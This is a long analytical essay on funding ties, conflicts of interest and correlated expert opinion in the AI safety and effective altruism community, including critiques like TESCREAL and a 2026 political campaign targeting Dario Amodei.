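A tie matters if it changes what someone does or how much weight their word deserves. It may give one person control over another, such as the power to fire them or end their grant. It may create a conflict of interest by giving someone a financial stake in their answer. It may determine who gets hired and so keep out people with other opinions. Or it may mean that opinions that seem independent depend on a single source.

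The responses to Joe Carlsmith's change of jobs show the difference between fair criticism and an insult. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains that he was leaving the funder, where he had worked full-time since 2019, to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. Holly Elmore's one-word reply, "Sellout", judged him as a person. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post instead questioned his financial incentives. Carlsmith had written that he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably quit or watch his Anthropic shares lose value, but that he saw "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". The commenter asked why he would take shares at all, since he might one day have to conclude that training or releasing a model was unsafe, and that conclusion could cost him a fortune. The commenter identified a specific tie, the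 decision it could distort and a remedy, and the criticism did not depend on any connection to EA.

Disclosure is a weaker remedy, but it takes little effort. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, tells readers at the top of the column that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Readers can then discount his opinion of the company, but they have no reason to discount facts they can check. He also says that AI companies make poor messengers about extinction, because people can reasonably suspect them of marketing, shifting blame or seeking rules that suit them.

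### How much twenty linked opinions are worth

People in AI safety often point to lists of prominent figures who share their worry. Such a list is more impressive when it reflects more separate judgements. If twenty equally reliable people each estimate the chance of a catastrophe and their errors are independent, many of those errors cancel out when a reader averages the estimates. But if all twenty learned the subject from the same mistaken book, they will err in the same direction, and averaging won't remove the shared error.

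The standard way to measure this is with *r*, the correlation between any two people's errors. If each person's error has variance σ², the average of *n* estimates has variance

σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

The average of *m* independent estimates has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people whose average would be as reliable as that of the *n* linked ones:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

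With twenty endorsers and a correlation of 0.5, *m* is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. With a correlation of 0.1, it is 20/2.9, or about 6.9. More names soon stop helping, because *m* can never exceed 1/*r*:

| Endorsers | Worth if *r* = 0 | Worth if *r* = 0.1 | Worth if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1.998 |

A correlation of 0.5 could mean that half the variance in each person's error comes from the shared book and half from individual quirks. Averaging removes the error from the quirks but not the error from the book.

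Outsiders are therefore very valuable. Adding one person whose errors are unrelated to the group's raises the total from 1.9 to 2.9, if the reader weights the estimates properly, while any number of further insiders would raise it to 2 at most.

The values 0.5 and 0.1 are only illustrations. To measure *r*, someone would have to know how wrong each person was, and nobody will know that until advanced AI has or hasn't caused a catastrophe. The formula also holds only if every pair of people is equally close, while real communities have close-knit groups and loosely connected members. And it concerns shared errors, not shared opinions. Twenty mathematicians who have each checked a proof will agree, but that doesn't mean they have copied a mistake.

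If a critic shows that twenty experts all learned from one another, readers have a reason to count them as two people, but not to believe the opposite of what they say. Agreement within even a very close community is still some evidence. However, counting the experts as two is too generous if the person who made the list invited only believers, because the list then proves only that twenty believers exist.

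### Dependence on one funder

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is an obvious candidate for a common source. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, another article by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, describes it as EA's main funder and reports that it decided to make AI safety a priority in 2016. By the end of 2023, Open Philanthropy had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on reducing AI risk, according to Quillette. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* puts 2025 giving by six EA-aligned grantmakers at $1.25 billion, though such funders also pay for things like malaria nets.

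Relying on one funder is risky even if the funder is fair. If any given funder has a 30% chance of backing an unorthodox project, then with only one funder, 70% of such projects get nothing. With five funders who judge independently, about 17% (0.7⁵) get nothing. But if all five read the same reports and trust the same advisers, the share rises back towards 70%.

Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote in a 2016 essay, which Quillette discusses, that close relationships among people devoted to the same cause brought a "greatly elevated risk that we aren't being objective". He accepted the risk because he was looking for "hits", rare successes big enough to justify many failures. He was willing to back work that was more than 90% likely to fail, and his ideal hit was an extremely important idea whose potential most of the world did not see.

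That is a defensible way to give money away. But a funder that looks for ideas outsiders reject can't treat their rejection as a warning, so it needs another way to notice mistakes. It also can't later point to the many experts who accept the idea as evidence if its own grants made some of them experts.

Carlsmith worked on a partial answer. The team he joined at Open Philanthropy, and eventually led, investigated the beliefs behind the organization's own priorities, which someone summed up early on as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Checking these beliefs is better than leaving them unexamined, and outsiders can challenge the published reports. But a legislator who reads one of those reports, then hears from a grantee and a grantee's former student, may in effect have heard from one source three times.

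Weiss-Blatt's article is mostly about recruitment. Drawing on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, she collects old forum posts in which effective altruists discuss which cause to present to the public. In 2011 one of them advised talking about "lives saved" in public and discussing the risk of extinction with "hardcore members". Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the other parts of effective altruism mattered only because they raised its visibility and eventually brought people into "the actual plot". In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism described its outreach as a funnel, and said that getting a few people all the way through mattered more than getting everyone to the next stage.

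Weiss-Blatt concludes that the founders planned "from day one" to mislead donors. The posts show that some influential members wanted to promote the less strange cause in public, which is bad enough, but they don't show a common plan. Several of the people she quotes were complaining about the practice, and a 2019 guide advised members to mention a range of causes so that newcomers wouldn't feel tricked. Donations also did pay for malaria nets.

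The funnel also matters when counting opinions. MacAskill observed in 2012 that newcomers tend to start out concerned about poverty or animals, then hear the arguments about extinction and often find them convincing. The arguments may be good, or the people who found them unconvincing may have drifted away, leaving only the convinced to be surveyed. Surveying current members can't show which explanation is right, but surveying people who left would help.

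### Paid fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) relayed the story and stressed that most of the main figures hold positions in several linked groups at once.

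"Infiltrates" is the wrong word because members of Congress chose to take these people on. American scientific societies have placed fellows in Congress since the 1970s, and few people find that sinister. The offices that host fellows can also ignore the advice they get from them.

Still, the arrangement could matter in two ways. A fellow who hopes for a later job at an organization with the same donor has a reason not to annoy that donor. Few congressional offices can afford their own AI experts, so whoever pays for the fellows also has some say in which kinds of experts legislators meet. An office that consults a fellow, a think tank and a university center may think it has three independent opinions when one donor has paid for all of them. To address this, Congress could hire more experts with public money, and advisers could disclose who pays them.

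To show that the fellows influenced policy, a critic would have to compare the bills and amendments from offices that had fellows with those from similar offices that didn't. Counting the fellows proves only that they had access.

### The ties around Anthropic

The family connections are closer than the ties in Washington. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed on its website that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters. Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board as part of the deal. The Amodeis later left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, who supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, was an early investor in Anthropic, and Karnofsky joined the company in 2025.

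This was a conflict of interest by any ordinary standard. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for disclosing it, but a reader in 2017 could reasonably have asked whether someone without a housemate at OpenAI would have approved the grant. That question is far better than Strom's talk of a clan because it is about one decision by named people.

The ties don't show that anybody invented the danger to make money. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that Dario Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013, when he had no job in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglect safety, and that he hoped to get them to cooperate. The same year he hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO.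 This is good evidence that his concern was sincere. But the podcast belonged to 80,000 Hours, EA's career service, so it also shows how close he was to the movement. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) notes that people consider him a key figure in the movement's early days, though he now denies any link.

A sincere person can still have a conflict of interest. *P(doom)*, Mathur's (2026) opinion piece in Imperial College's student newspaper, describes the investor Jaan Tallinn telling people around the UN General Assembly that he was "completely terrified" of where the industry was going. This was shortly before an Anthropic stock market listing that could make him billions of dollars. Tallinn says he invests because he is terrified that AI will kill everyone, and Mathur is inclined to believe him. Even so, Tallinn's financial stake would make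 him the wrong person to judge whether Anthropic is safe.

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Williams published his argument that EA is too tied to the AI industry to stop it. The timing fits his argument, because a charity's income can depend on Anthropic's share price. If a charity expected $10 million a year from Anthropic employees who own shares, and a ban on superhuman AI would halve the share price, supporting the ban could cost the charity $5 million a year. Its staff might support the ban anyway, but they would be choosing between their budget and their mission, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether an objection to the ban was sincere or motivated by money.

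The money is not evidence for Williams's other charge, that the movement is too open to handing the future to AI, because that charge is about beliefs. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, makes a similar complaint in the same magazine, but about utilitarians at AI companies. He thinks they might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AIs. To extend this complaint to EA as a whole, a critic would need to show how many of its members or funders hold that view.

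Some people with ties to the network are willing to criticize Anthropic. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that their center organized a statement on the company's risk-taking, released the day before the listing, and that more than 1,000 people signed it, including Nobel laureates. The center has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. Such funding evidently doesn't always stop an organization from criticizing Anthropic, though we can't tell from one example how many others have kept quiet.

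A better test of Williams's thesis would use a division that already exists. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* describes one camp that tends to favor voluntary commitments by AI companies and another that wants binding standards, like those medicines must meet before sale. If ties to the industry shape opinion, people whose employers or donors own Anthropic shares should mostly belong to the first camp. Anyone with a list of names could check this. Even if they do, the ties might not be the cause, because people who trust the companies are also more likely to work for them.

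### How a community comes to agree

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examine how people in AI safety come to share beliefs. They looked at web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and they contend that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with common values and ways of producing knowledge.

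They illustrate this with an imaginary student. She joins a campus club because she cares about the ethics of computing, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows the forums. She chooses a career in reducing AI risk, takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers on those same forums. Nobody has deceived her, but her friends, career advice and reading have all come from the same community, so if that community has made a mistake, she is badly placed to notice it.

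*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that Ahmed and colleagues also found that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that a fairly small group has an outsized influence on policy. As a remedy, the paper proposes a code of conduct requiring researchers to publish their materials and report the results of attempts to disprove their own claims, so that strangers could challenge those claims.

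This is the best reason to think that *r* is well above zero, although an ethnography can't measure it. But it isn't evidence that the community is wrong. Medical students also learn from the same textbooks and marry one another, and most of what they believe about infection is true. Patients recover or die, which eventually exposes bad medical theories. People who study a catastrophe that has not happened get much less correction from events, so they need more from critics.

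Some AI safety researchers cut themselves off from academic criticism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that researchers who worried about extinction built "their own intellectual ecosystem" and so escaped academia's baggage, but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. Anonymous review by people who don't like you is slow and annoying, but it catches errors that friends miss.

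*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analyzes a network of more than 6,000 papers and finds that safety and ethics researchers both connect mainly within their own field, with only fragile links between the two. It traces AI safety's direction partly to EA's influence. But the AI ethics scholars who criticize that influence also belong to a cluster, so their criticisms are not independent of one another.

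### TESCREAL and the argument from ancestry

Gebru and Torres make a much broader criticism of networks in the 2024 paper that DAIR presents on its TESCREAL page. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism (using technology to enhance human beings), extropianism (an early libertarian form of transhumanism), singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The singularity is a hoped-for or feared moment when technological change becomes fast enough to transform human life, and modern cosmists look forward to humanity spreading through space.

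Gebru and Torres begin their argument with Francis Galton and the first eugenicists, who wanted to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others. They connect these eugenicists to what came later through the biologist Julian Huxley, who published an essay on transhumanism in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, according to Globaia's summary of the paper. In the 1990s biotechnology made it possible in principle to improve people within one generation, and Gebru and Torres call the movement that followed a second wave of eugenics. They say that the seven ideologies descend from it, share many members, and promise a paradise while warning of an apocalypse. They also point to a preoccupation with IQ and to racist or otherwise discriminatory remarks by leading figures.

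Finally, they argue that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI, though they concede that many people who work on AGI don't subscribe to them.

Other writers have adopted the label. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI, uses it to argue that AI safety has "deep ties to eugenics", and Mathur uses it to explain Silicon Valley's politics. Both take the genealogy from Gebru and Torres, so the three sources share a single argument.

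The ancestry of an idea can explain what people do now if they still use the idea and would act differently without it. A fair example is Beckstead's suggestion that saving a life in a rich country may matter more because people there produce and innovate more. Someone who values people partly for their output is using a standard that eugenicists also used, and where that standard led before is a reason for caution. Parents who choose embryos for intelligence, a practice Bostrom discusses in *Superintelligence*, also share the eugenicists' aim of improving the stock, though no state forces them to. Critics and defenders disagree about how much that difference matters morally.

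But people also adopt ideas without adopting the purposes of those who introduced them. Galton, a eugenicist, introduced the statistical concept of correlation. Anyone calculating how much weight to give the endorsements of twenty linked people has to use that concept, and doing so doesn't make them a eugenicist.

DAIR also makes a causal claim, that discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI "as a result" of its roots, and that this produces systems that harm marginalized groups. To support this, its researchers would need to show that people without those roots build fairer systems. Gebru's best-known experiment suggests otherwise. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and found error rates of up to about 35% for darker-skinned women and under 1% for lighter-skinned men. Nobody built those programs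 to reach AGI. Unrepresentative data and careless testing explain the result, and they could explain much of the bias in language models too.

The bundle is also a poor guide to policy. Jaiswal's summary of *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, lists the billionaires whom Gebru and Torres connect to these ideologies. They include Moskovitz, who has spent a fortune on AI safety, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who regards AI safety as an obstacle. Torres replies that the two sides' visions of the future are nearly identical. That may be true of the distant future, but governments have to decide in the next few years whether to license or forbid large training runs, and knowing that someone is a "TESCREAList" doesn't reveal their position on that question.

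Torres (2026), in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, applies the TESCREAL label to Amodei, using a New York Times profile. In 2007 Amodei told a visiting friend about *The Singularity Is Near*, a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Torres had read the same book a year or so earlier, came to embrace its vision, and later worked as Kurzweil's research assistant, but now rejects that vision. Torres's own history illustrates how little a reading list reveals about what someone thinks twenty years later. The profile's account of Amodei's involvement in EA and rationalism is better evidence because it concerns what he did with the ideas.

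Brennan, who counted cult-like groups among the rationalists, asks in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* whether the label explains anything. Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding the other six, when an effective altruist may well worry about AI and have no interest in enhancing humans. Torres also objects to the community's fondness for wild thought experiments and what they might imply about how to act. Brennan thinks Torres mistakes the premises of these discussions for the participants' beliefs. *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* answers the charge that TESCREAL is a substitute religion by pointing out that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least 1933, when a group of them published the Humanist Manifesto.

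This is a good defence of individuals, but it works less well for institutions, because a fund can move a lot of money based on a premise that half its applicants privately doubt. And some people, such as Bankman-Fried, do act on the thought experiments.

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh reply from the left in their essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025) introduces Hughes as director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and Sennesh as a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University. They accuse critics of tying a variety of futurist ideas into one toxic, reactionary bundle and then linking it to racism and right-wing politics. Their best point is that hopes of improving humanity through technology have never belonged only to the right, so a critic can't infer someone's politics from an interest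 in living longer. But the charge of "conspiracy theory" is unfair, because Gebru and Torres cite open friendships, published books and public grants, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom do fit several of the TESCREAL labels.

A post on the effective altruists' forum, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, applies the same method to the critics, tracing their ideas back to Christian theology. One commenter thought its serious point was that critics of technology have also absorbed contestable ideas from an old tradition and now mistake them for common sense, but admitted that the post probably works better as "a bit of a sophisticated troll". The post is still a useful reminder that almost everyone's opinions have a disreputable source somewhere in their history, so finding one can't settle who is right.

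The most useful argument in Gebru and Torres's paper doesn't depend on its claims about intellectual ancestry. They argue that engineers can't properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody has specified what it should and shouldn't do. By contrast, a bridge has a specified load limit and a drug has an approved use. Many people in AI safety worry about the same problem, and they could discuss it with Gebru without first agreeing about historical figures such as Julian Huxley.

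### Concern outside the network

Alexander argues that fear of AI is common among experts who are neither funded by one particular donor nor working for companies with something to sell, which suggests that it doesn't come only from those groups. He cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted AI safety research to get more priority.

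Grace runs AI Impacts, which began as a project of Yudkowsky's institute, so the survey comes from inside the network. That is a reason to read the questions closely, but most respondents don't belong to the network. A more serious worry is that people who care about the subject may have been more willing to reply. The 1,580 researchers' opinions also aren't independent, since they read the same journals and news. If the correlation between their opinions were 0.1, their average would be about as informative as ten independent opinions, and at 0.01 about 94. Knowing how to build AI models also doesn't make them experts on how civilizations end.

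Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind current AI. Hinton quit Google in 2023 to warn the public, and put the chance that AI would destroy humanity between 10% and 50%. Bengio turned to activism the same year. Both men were famous long before EA had money to give them. Bengio has since founded a nonprofit whose donors include Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, but his warnings came first, so the grants can't have caused them.

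Hinton and Bengio have been colleagues for decades and aren't fully independent of each other. LeCun, who has much the same background, isn't worried. He also runs an AI company worth $3 billion, as Alexander notes, so critics who distrust Amodei because of his shares should be equally careful with LeCun.

Alexander also cites people who left AI companies to warn about them. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon gave up a large sum. Their sacrifices are strong evidence that the worry is not a marketing stunt, but weaker evidence that it arises independently of the network, because someone can break with a company and keep the same friends, as Goertzel says Coxon did.

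Alexander's evidence refutes the idea that AI companies or a single funder made up the danger, but it gives much less support to any particular estimate of the risk. A researcher who puts the risk at 10% disagrees sharply with Yudkowsky, and the 72% who want more safety research haven't endorsed a ban, a licensing system or a treaty. The evidence also doesn't address the complaints about power, because thousands of scientists could share the worry while one donor still paid for most of the people who explain it to Congress.

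## How political campaigns choose one face for AI risk

A columnist who makes Bankman-Fried the face of AI safety may simply dislike him, but in September 2026 people around Donald Trump deliberately set out to make Dario Amodei the face of AI risk. The left-wing organizer Saul Alinsky recommended this method in *Rules for Radicals* (1971), telling activists to "pick the target, freeze it, personalize it, and polarize it."

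Campaigners who want to defeat a policy pick an opponent whom people recognize or can soon learn to recognize. They associate that opponent with traits the audience dislikes, whether or not those traits have anything to do with the policy, and then present the policy as the opponent's cause. For example, a proposed rule might require outside auditors to test powerful AI models. Most voters have no opinion about auditors, but they know which political side they are on. A politician who likes the rule now has to explain to supporters why he agrees with someone they despise, and he may decide that backing it isn't worth the trouble.

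Voters can reasonably consider who backs a bill. Few have time to read it, and it is useful to know if tobacco companies are paying for a campaign about smoking. This shortcut misleads voters when a campaigner picks out a policy's least popular supporter and presents him as the person behind it.

### The Unabomber billboard

In May 2012, the Heartland Institute, a libertarian think tank in Chicago that disputes mainstream climate science, made a crude attempt to link belief in global warming to a notorious killer. Bangor Daily News' *Plug pulled on controversial global warming billboard* (2012) describes an electronic billboard beside an expressway with a mugshot of Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose homemade bombs had killed three people. The billboard read "I still believe in Global Warming. Do you?" Heartland planned more billboards with the cult leader Charles Manson, Fidel Castro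 and Osama bin Laden.

Heartland said on its website that the most prominent believers in global warming were "murderers, tyrants, and madmen", not scientists (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2012). The reasoning, according to a press release quoted in Legal Planet's *Murderers, Tyrants, Global Warming and the Heartland Institute* (2012), was that these men's statements differed "very little" from those of United Nations spokespeople.

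The website's claim was false. The press release might have been accurate, but it would still prove nothing. Suppose that 60% of adults believe in global warming and that murderers are like everyone else in this respect. Of 20 murderers, about 12 would believe in it and 8 wouldn't. Heartland could put the 12 on its billboards, and its opponents could reply with the 8.

The billboard went live on a Thursday afternoon. By 4 p.m. Eastern the next day, allies and opponents had complained so loudly that Heartland's president, Joe Bast, promised to switch it off within the hour. One climate skeptic had refused to take part in a Heartland event if the campaign went ahead. Bast called the billboard "deliberately provocative", according to The Week's *Heartland's ballsy attack on climate-change theory*. The institute described it as an experiment and added, in a statement quoted on thinc.blog (2012),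 "We do not apologize for running the ad." The insurer State Farm then ended its association with Heartland, citing the billboard. A second insurer, USAA, also withdrew, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Unabomber Billboard Continues To Hurt Heartland Institute*.

Heartland lost supporters and funding, but it's unclear whether any driver changed their mind about the climate. The link to Kaczynski was also absurd, because he had no role in climate science or policy. In 2026 the campaigners picked a man who builds AI, warns about it and asks for rules, so the link is much harder to dismiss.

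### From a "complex" to a person

Before anyone settled on a single face for AI risk, David Sacks, the investor and podcast host who advises Trump on AI, attacked a network. He called it the "Doomer Industrial Complex", a well-funded group of organizations that he says includes former Biden officials. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had a narrower target. Nolan and Forlini quote him complaining, in a dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use its models, of effective altruism's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and of an attempt to "strong arm the United States military into submission". People can reasonably disagree about whether a supplier should set limits on what an army does with its product, but Hegseth framed the dispute as a question of whether Anthropic was on America's side.

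On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of concentrating on beating each other, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He was more measured the next day, when he told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He feared that it would, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners", and he thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead.

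Coxon's most quoted claim was about what his colleagues believe. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger soon replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. The claim then no longer depended on Coxon's word, and refuting it meant answering Hubinger, but the critics investigated Coxon instead.

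In *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, published on the conservative site Townhall on 10 September, Bolt (2026) wrote that the story had become "a lot more complicated". Five days later, Goertzel published details that he and his son had found about Coxon. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022 he reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, though Goertzel calls the exact figure "online gossip". Goertzel concludes that Coxon joined the AI companies to change them from within, as 80,000 Hours had long advised people to do.

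The scholarship, if Coxon received it, is decent evidence that he cared about long-term risks before he worked on large models. The college's donors are much weaker evidence, since students rarely share the politics of everyone who funds their school. Goertzel also mentions in passing that Bankman-Fried came from the same movement, but that isn't evidence about Coxon. Goertzel is fairer to Coxon than these points suggest. He thinks Coxon's fear is heartfelt, rates him highly as a researcher, and says that trying to change the companies from inside "isn't a stupid idea".

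Coxon's earlier beliefs affect how much weight his alarm deserves. If, for example, 30% of open-minded researchers would quit in alarm at a reckless company and 5% at a careful one, a resignation favors "reckless" by six to one. A researcher who arrived already convinced of the danger might quit 60% of the time at a reckless company and 40% of the time at a careful one, so his resignation favors "reckless" by only 1.5 to one. Goertzel has therefore given readers a reason to discount Coxon's alarm.

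Pirate Wires made a more serious allegation on 24 September, in a post that SmokingJoe (2026) copied to the conservative forum Free Republic under the title *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. Coxon had insisted that he wasn't working with outside organizations, but unnamed sources told Pirate Wires that a public relations firm with many AI safety clients was booking his interviews. Denying that he had a publicist would be a reason to trust him less, though having one isn't wrong. So far, those anonymous sources are the only evidence for the allegation.

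Critics focused less on Coxon's own disclosure that he still owns shares in OpenAI. A slowdown would probably reduce their value, so he had a financial reason to keep quiet, though embarrassing Anthropic before its stock market listing might have helped OpenAI. Asking him about those shares is more relevant than asking where he studied in 2021.

### The "hoax" posts

Amodei had again called for an industry-wide slowdown, outside audits and international guardrails, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*. On Monday 14 September, Trump answered with a barrage of posts on Truth Social. He blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Trump grouped fear of AI with the Russia investigation, climate change and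 his own impeachments.

These things have little in common except that Trump's supporters have learned to reject them. Someone who already believes that the Russia investigation was a fraud doesn't need to learn anything about AI to know how to react. Trump also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". If the president is the guardrail, asking for another one implies that he isn't good enough, so a Republican senator who wants audits has insulted him. Nolan and Forlini report that some people fear the attacks could break up the bipartisan agreement quietly forming on AI rules.

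Other officials joined in within a day or so. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", presenting a philosophy of charity as the opposite of patriotism. Its undersecretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", according to Scribner. By 17 September the effort was organized enough that *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described effective altruists as the administration's chosen enemy.

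### The memo about Amodei

The following week a memo began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained a copy, attribute it in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* to an unnamed Trump political adviser who doesn't work for the White House. The memo is therefore not official policy, though the adviser wrote it with Trump in mind.

The adviser presents effective altruism as a fringe, cultish movement that "built the AI-doom pipeline", and names Amodei among the people who built its network. The adviser's "Anthropic knot" also includes Amodei's sister Daniela and her husband, who once ran a philanthropy that funded AI safety.

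The adviser's claim has some basis. Amodei was close to the effective altruism movement by 2013, and Torres, who has no sympathy for Trump, also counts Amodei among its first members. But being an early member doesn't make him a founder. Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, and neither runs a company known to Trump's supporters. Calling Amodei a founding father lets the adviser blame him for everything any effective altruist has said since.

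The adviser writes that the movement puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living" and possible machine minds over Americans. The word "over" implies that helping one group means neglecting the other. Some effective altruists do think that shrimp can suffer and give money to reduce it, but donating to a shrimp charity doesn't mean choosing shrimp over one's family, any more than donating to a dog shelter does. The complaint about foreigners is closer to the truth, since the movement sends money abroad to save more lives. People who think charity begins at home have a real disagreement with the movement, but it isn't about AI.

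Curi and Caputo call the rest of the list "a veritable parade of horribles" for conservatives. It includes abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds". They report that the adviser doesn't directly tie any of these to Amodei. Bankman-Fried is also mentioned, though the adviser doesn't connect them to him either.

Readers connect two facts without being told to. Suppose a school newsletter reports, "Mr. Hill joined us as caretaker in March. In April, two laptops disappeared." Both sentences may be true, and nobody has accused Mr. Hill of anything. But readers assume that a writer puts two facts together for a reason, and the obvious reason here is that Mr. Hill took the laptops. The philosopher Paul Grice called this kind of implied meaning an implicature. It is useful to campaigners because they can deny having meant it. If Mr. Hill complains, the editor can reply that nobody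 called him a thief.

The remedy is to write out the missing sentence and ask what would support it:

| Item in the memo | What a reader may conclude | What the adviser would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| Shrimp | Amodei cares more about shrimp than about families | Something Amodei has said or paid for |
| Abortion | Amodei's AI rules are part of a campaign for abortion | Any connection between the two |
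| Rights for "digital minds" | Anthropic wants the law to treat software as people | A proposal from Anthropic for such a law |
| Bankman-Fried | Amodei is dishonest too | That he knew about the fraud or took part in it |

The adviser could have made a real argument about digital minds, because Anthropic does research on whether its models might have welfare that matters morally. Many voters would find that research strange and might want to know whether it affects how the company builds its products. Bankman-Fried did invest in Anthropic, but that doesn't show that the two men had similar characters. The abortion complaint is the oddest, because someone who really put hypothetical future people above the living would be more likely to oppose abortion than to support it. The adviser's complaints therefore don't describe a coherent set of beliefs, though they are all about things that Trump's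 supporters dislike.

Journalists and editors can produce the same effect with less effort. *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism* (Atwell, 2026), a Townhall column published on 6 December, continued the attack on the movement. Its keywords list "Sam Bankman-Fried" directly before "Anthropic" and include "fraud" twice.

### The case against slowing down

The officials also make arguments that deserve an answer regardless of Amodei. Trump says a slowdown would squander America's lead over China. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) explains that officials who treat technological leadership as a matter of national security can present any delay as dangerous in itself. If the United States stopped and China didn't, the most powerful AI would belong to the Chinese government, and the danger of losing control of it would remain.

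Amodei has asked for international guardrails, though, so the dispute is about whether China would agree to them and whether anyone could check that it complied. Officials can reasonably doubt both. But if superhuman AI would escape any government's control, it would help little that an American company built it first. The argument about China therefore depends on AI staying under control, and calling the danger a hoax doesn't establish that it will. Someone who thinks the danger is small but real has to weigh it against the danger of falling behind, and can't do that by asking who is loyal to America.

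A second complaint is that nobody elected the effective altruists. Wang (2026) describes a "premeditated effort" to win public support for an AI slowdown through political action committees, philanthropies, research nonprofits and advocacy groups. The investigation, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, appeared in The Stanford Review, a conservative student paper. The movement's donors are rich, though they also fund causes unrelated to AI.

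Voters should know who pays for the campaigns they see, and a group that hides its donors deserves suspicion. But most political campaigns plan ahead and work with allies, as the administration does with its own memes. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts went further and suggested that the alarm after Coxon's resignation was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, timed for election season. They would need evidence that people faked the alarm, since a planned announcement can still be sincere. Sacks is also unelected, as is Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who took a phone call from Trump on stage at the podcast hosts' conference on the day of the hoax posts. A slowdown would leave Nvidia with unsold chips, so any objection to money and access applies to both sides.

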